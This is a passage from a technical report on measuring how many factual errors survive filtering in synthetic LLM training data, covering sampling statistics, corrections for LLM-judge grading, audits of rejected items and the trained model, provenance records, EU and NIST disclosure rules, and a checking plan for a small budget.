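| Items checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Time |
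|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 10 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 167 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

Finding even a few errors widens the range quickly. Three errors in 300 items give an estimate of 1%, but the true rate could be from 0.2% to 2.9%. These limits assume that the checkers never miss an error. If they catch only 80% of errors, a clean sample of 300 shows only that the rate is below about 1.25%.

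The items must also be independent. Ten rewrites of one page may all repeat the same wrong date, so 300 items from 30 pages contain much less information than 300 items from 300 pages. A simple solution is to pick pages at random and check one rewrite of each, giving more weight to pages with more rewrites.

Errors are likely to be concentrated in certain parts of the data, especially items about obscure facts. Suppose 5% of accepted items are about small towns and 30% of those are wrong, while only 1% of the others are. The overall error rate is 2.45%. A random sample of 300 would include about 15 items on small towns, too few for a useful estimate of their error rate (the margin would be about ±23 percentage points). Checking 150 items from each group reduces that margin to about ±7 points. The developer can still estimate the overall rate by weighting the groups at 5% and 95%, and in this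 example the margin on that estimate is slightly smaller than with the random sample.

To sort facts by rarity, developers can count the training documents that mention each fact's subject. In rejection sampling, they should also group items by number of attempts, since answers that took many attempts are more often wrong. A team that can make only 300 checks could sensibly use half of them on the riskiest groups.

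### Combining human and model labels

People can check hundreds of items and a model can check millions, so several recent methods use the human labels to correct the model's.

One method starts with the filter's acceptance rate, a. If φ and ψ are known, the share of generated items that are wrong is

p = (φ − a) / (φ − ψ).

The town-history grader accepted 84% of all items, 95% of correct items (φ) and 40% of items with errors (ψ). The formula therefore correctly gives the share of items with errors before filtering as p = 0.11 / 0.55 = 20%. If a test with easy planted errors had put ψ at 20%, the formula would give p as 14.7%, and the estimated error rate among accepted items would be 3.5% instead of the true 9.5%.

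*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction and adds confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in φ and ψ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction fails when its denominator, φ − ψ, is close to zero. This difference measures how well the grader separates right answers from wrong ones, and when it is near zero, small errors in φ or ψ cause large errors in the result.

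The denominator can also change with the generator. On biology questions, it was 0.53 when Gemma 4 31B graded Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 when it graded Gemma 3. In one such comparison, Fiedler found that using one generator's φ and ψ for both led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which generator was more accurate. A developer who changes generators should therefore measure φ and ψ again.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need φ or ψ. Suppose a second grading model, which can see the sources, reviews 20,000 accepted items and flags 12.1% as wrong. People check a random 300 of those items and find 28 errors (9.3%), while the model flags 36 (12.0%). The model overestimates the error rate in this sample by 2.7 percentage points, so subtracting 2.7 points from 12.1% gives a corrected estimate of 9.4%.

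*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is correct on average and gives its variance, which can be written as

f(1 − f)/n + [d − (f − e)²]/m

f is the share of items the grader flags, e is the true error rate, d is the share of items on which the grader and people disagree, n is the number of items that only the grader labeled, and m is the number of items that people check. The last term usually dominates because m is small, so the benefit depends on how often the grader agrees with people.

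With an error rate of 9.5%, 300 human labels alone give a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Adding labels from a grader that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct items reduces the margin to 2.9 points, about the same as 100 more human labels would. A grader that catches 95% and wrongly flags 1% reduces it to 1.4 points. A grader no better than the one in the original filter would hardly help. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, gives the model's labels less weight when they are unreliable. In Fiedler's simulations, it was steadier than the φ and ψ correction.

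*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's failure rate from a small trusted set and a much larger set that only a grader has labelled. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) ranked models on difficult science questions with trusted labels for only 5% of the items. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the true one, but the interval ran from 0.45 to 0.89. These methods can make limited human checking go further, but they can't replace it.

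### The rejected set

Checking a sample of rejected items against the same sources shows how many true claims the filter discards. It also reveals any bias against recent facts, rounded numbers or obscure subjects. It doesn't find surviving errors directly, because rejected items never reach the student model. The town-history filter rejected 160 items, of which 40, or a quarter, were true. Checking a sample of 100 would measure that share to within about 8 percentage points and take 17 hours at ten minutes per item.

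Sampling both sets also gives ψ for the generator's own errors, without planting any. In the town-history example:

- 84% of items were accepted and 9.5% of those were wrong, so wrong accepted items make up 8% of everything generated.
- 16% were rejected and 75% of those were wrong, which is another 12%.
- p is therefore 20%, and ψ is 8/20, or 40%.

With 300 accepted and 100 rejected items, the margin for ψ is about 9 points. The estimate is much less precise when very few errors survive, and planted errors are then more useful.

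### The trained student

The last place to check is the student model, which can be tested on a fixed set of factual questions whose correct answers come from reliable records. This test can detect damage that checking single items would miss, such as when training on new, true facts makes the student forget others. It doesn't show which item caused a wrong answer, and it covers only the facts in the questions. It also requires a training run, although a small trial run may be enough to find large problems.

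People should write the questions and keep them away from every generator and grader in the pipeline. If the questions leak, a generator may produce training text that answers them, and scores will rise without any general improvement. The set should stay the same across generations so that changes in the score reflect the student. Three groups of questions are useful:

- Facts the student knew before training, to detect forgetting.
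- Facts in the synthetic data, including some that the audit found to be wrong there, to see whether the student learned the false version.
- Obscure facts that are absent from the synthetic data, to see whether the student has started to guess.

With 500 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error for one score is about 4 points. A loss of one or two points could be chance, though comparing two students question by question is more precise than comparing their totals. The questions must also be hard enough to show a difference, and the eight facts in the SynthSentry trial were too easy.

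### Records of each item's history

Once an error is found, a developer can use records of how each item was made and graded to trace how far it has spread. These records can include the source page and its version, the generator, the prompt, the number of attempts, the grader, the evidence it saw, its verdict and the acceptance threshold. If an audit finds the error 1874 in one rewrite of the Ashby Falls page, the developer can search the records for the other rewrites of that page. If a grader proves unreliable on dates, the developer can regrade only the items that grader accepted.

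At about 200 bytes per item, records for the 1.35 billion samples in FinePhrase would take up about 270 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Reconstructing the same information later may be impossible. Records also need to accompany any dataset a developer shares.

Official disclosure rules cover only part of this. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a company offering a general-purpose model in the EU must state whether it generated synthetic data to train the model and whether that data is text, images or another type. It must also name any model that generated the data and is on the market, and describe any that is not, including its own unreleased models.

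The synthetic data section of the European Commission's template has no field for the grader, the filtering rule or an error rate. The section excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, so it probably doesn't cover a model that only filters. These details may be missing because the Commission designed the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

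The US standards agency NIST has published a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI. It suggests that developers remove duplicates from synthetic data, measure its share of the training set to guard against model collapse, and document where the data came from. None of these steps checks whether the text is true. The guide also recommends modelling measurement error in pre-release tests, which is similar to estimating φ and ψ, but it doesn't apply this to filters.

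*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a newer NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), is also voluntary. Its basic template for models requires only identifying information and leaves training details optional. For datasets, it recommends that developers disclose known limitations that users might not notice. A measured rate of surviving errors would fit well among these limitations.

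### Tested and untested proposals

Few of these proposals have direct evidence from factual training data.

| Proposal | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Detection rates in clinical records, papers and other texts | Whether they predict ψ for a generator's own factual errors |
| Human labels combined with model labels | Simulations and benchmarks with known answers | Estimates of surviving errors in a real training set |
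| Consistency alarms | One demonstration with 25 comparisons | Whether they find bad graders in a working filter |
| SynthSentry | Small collections, mostly artificial | Text from repeated generations, rival detectors and any benefit to a student |
| Program checks on quoted passages | Scoring of Gemini's findings by Parekh and colleagues | Use in a full-scale filter |
| Records of each item's history | No controlled test | How many errors they help developers remove |

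Having people check a random sample doesn't need the same kind of trial, because its margins of error follow from probability theory. The results still depend on good sources and careful checkers.

### Priorities for a small budget

A team with about 100 hours for checking could run its pipeline on a pilot batch and work in this order:

1. **Keep records of every item.** This takes little work at the start and may be impossible to do later. The other checks also need the records to divide samples by source, grader and number of attempts.
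2. **Check 300 accepted items against sources (50 hours).** This measures the surviving error rate directly and can expose shared false beliefs. Half of the items should come from obscure subjects or answers that took many attempts.
3. **Check 100 rejected items (17 hours).** Together with the accepted sample, this gives an estimate of ψ for natural errors and shows whether the filter is discarding rare or recent facts.
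4. **Test the grader with 200 planted errors (about 8 hours).** The team can imitate errors it found in the first two samples and repeat the test whenever the grader or its prompt changes.
5. **Check the most frequently rewritten sources (the remaining 25 hours).** A team that mainly rewrites web pages should do this before testing the grader, because one bad page can produce many false items. A team using Self-Instruct has no such pages and can spend the time on more accepted items.
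6. **Test the student on fixed questions.** This comes last because it requires a training run and gives little information about which items to fix. It becomes essential if the student will write the next generation's data.

Consistency alarms are worth adding only if the pipeline already has two graders. Adopting SynthSentry can wait until it has been tested on a larger scale, since even a perfect detector of synthetic text could not be used to determine which founding date is right.
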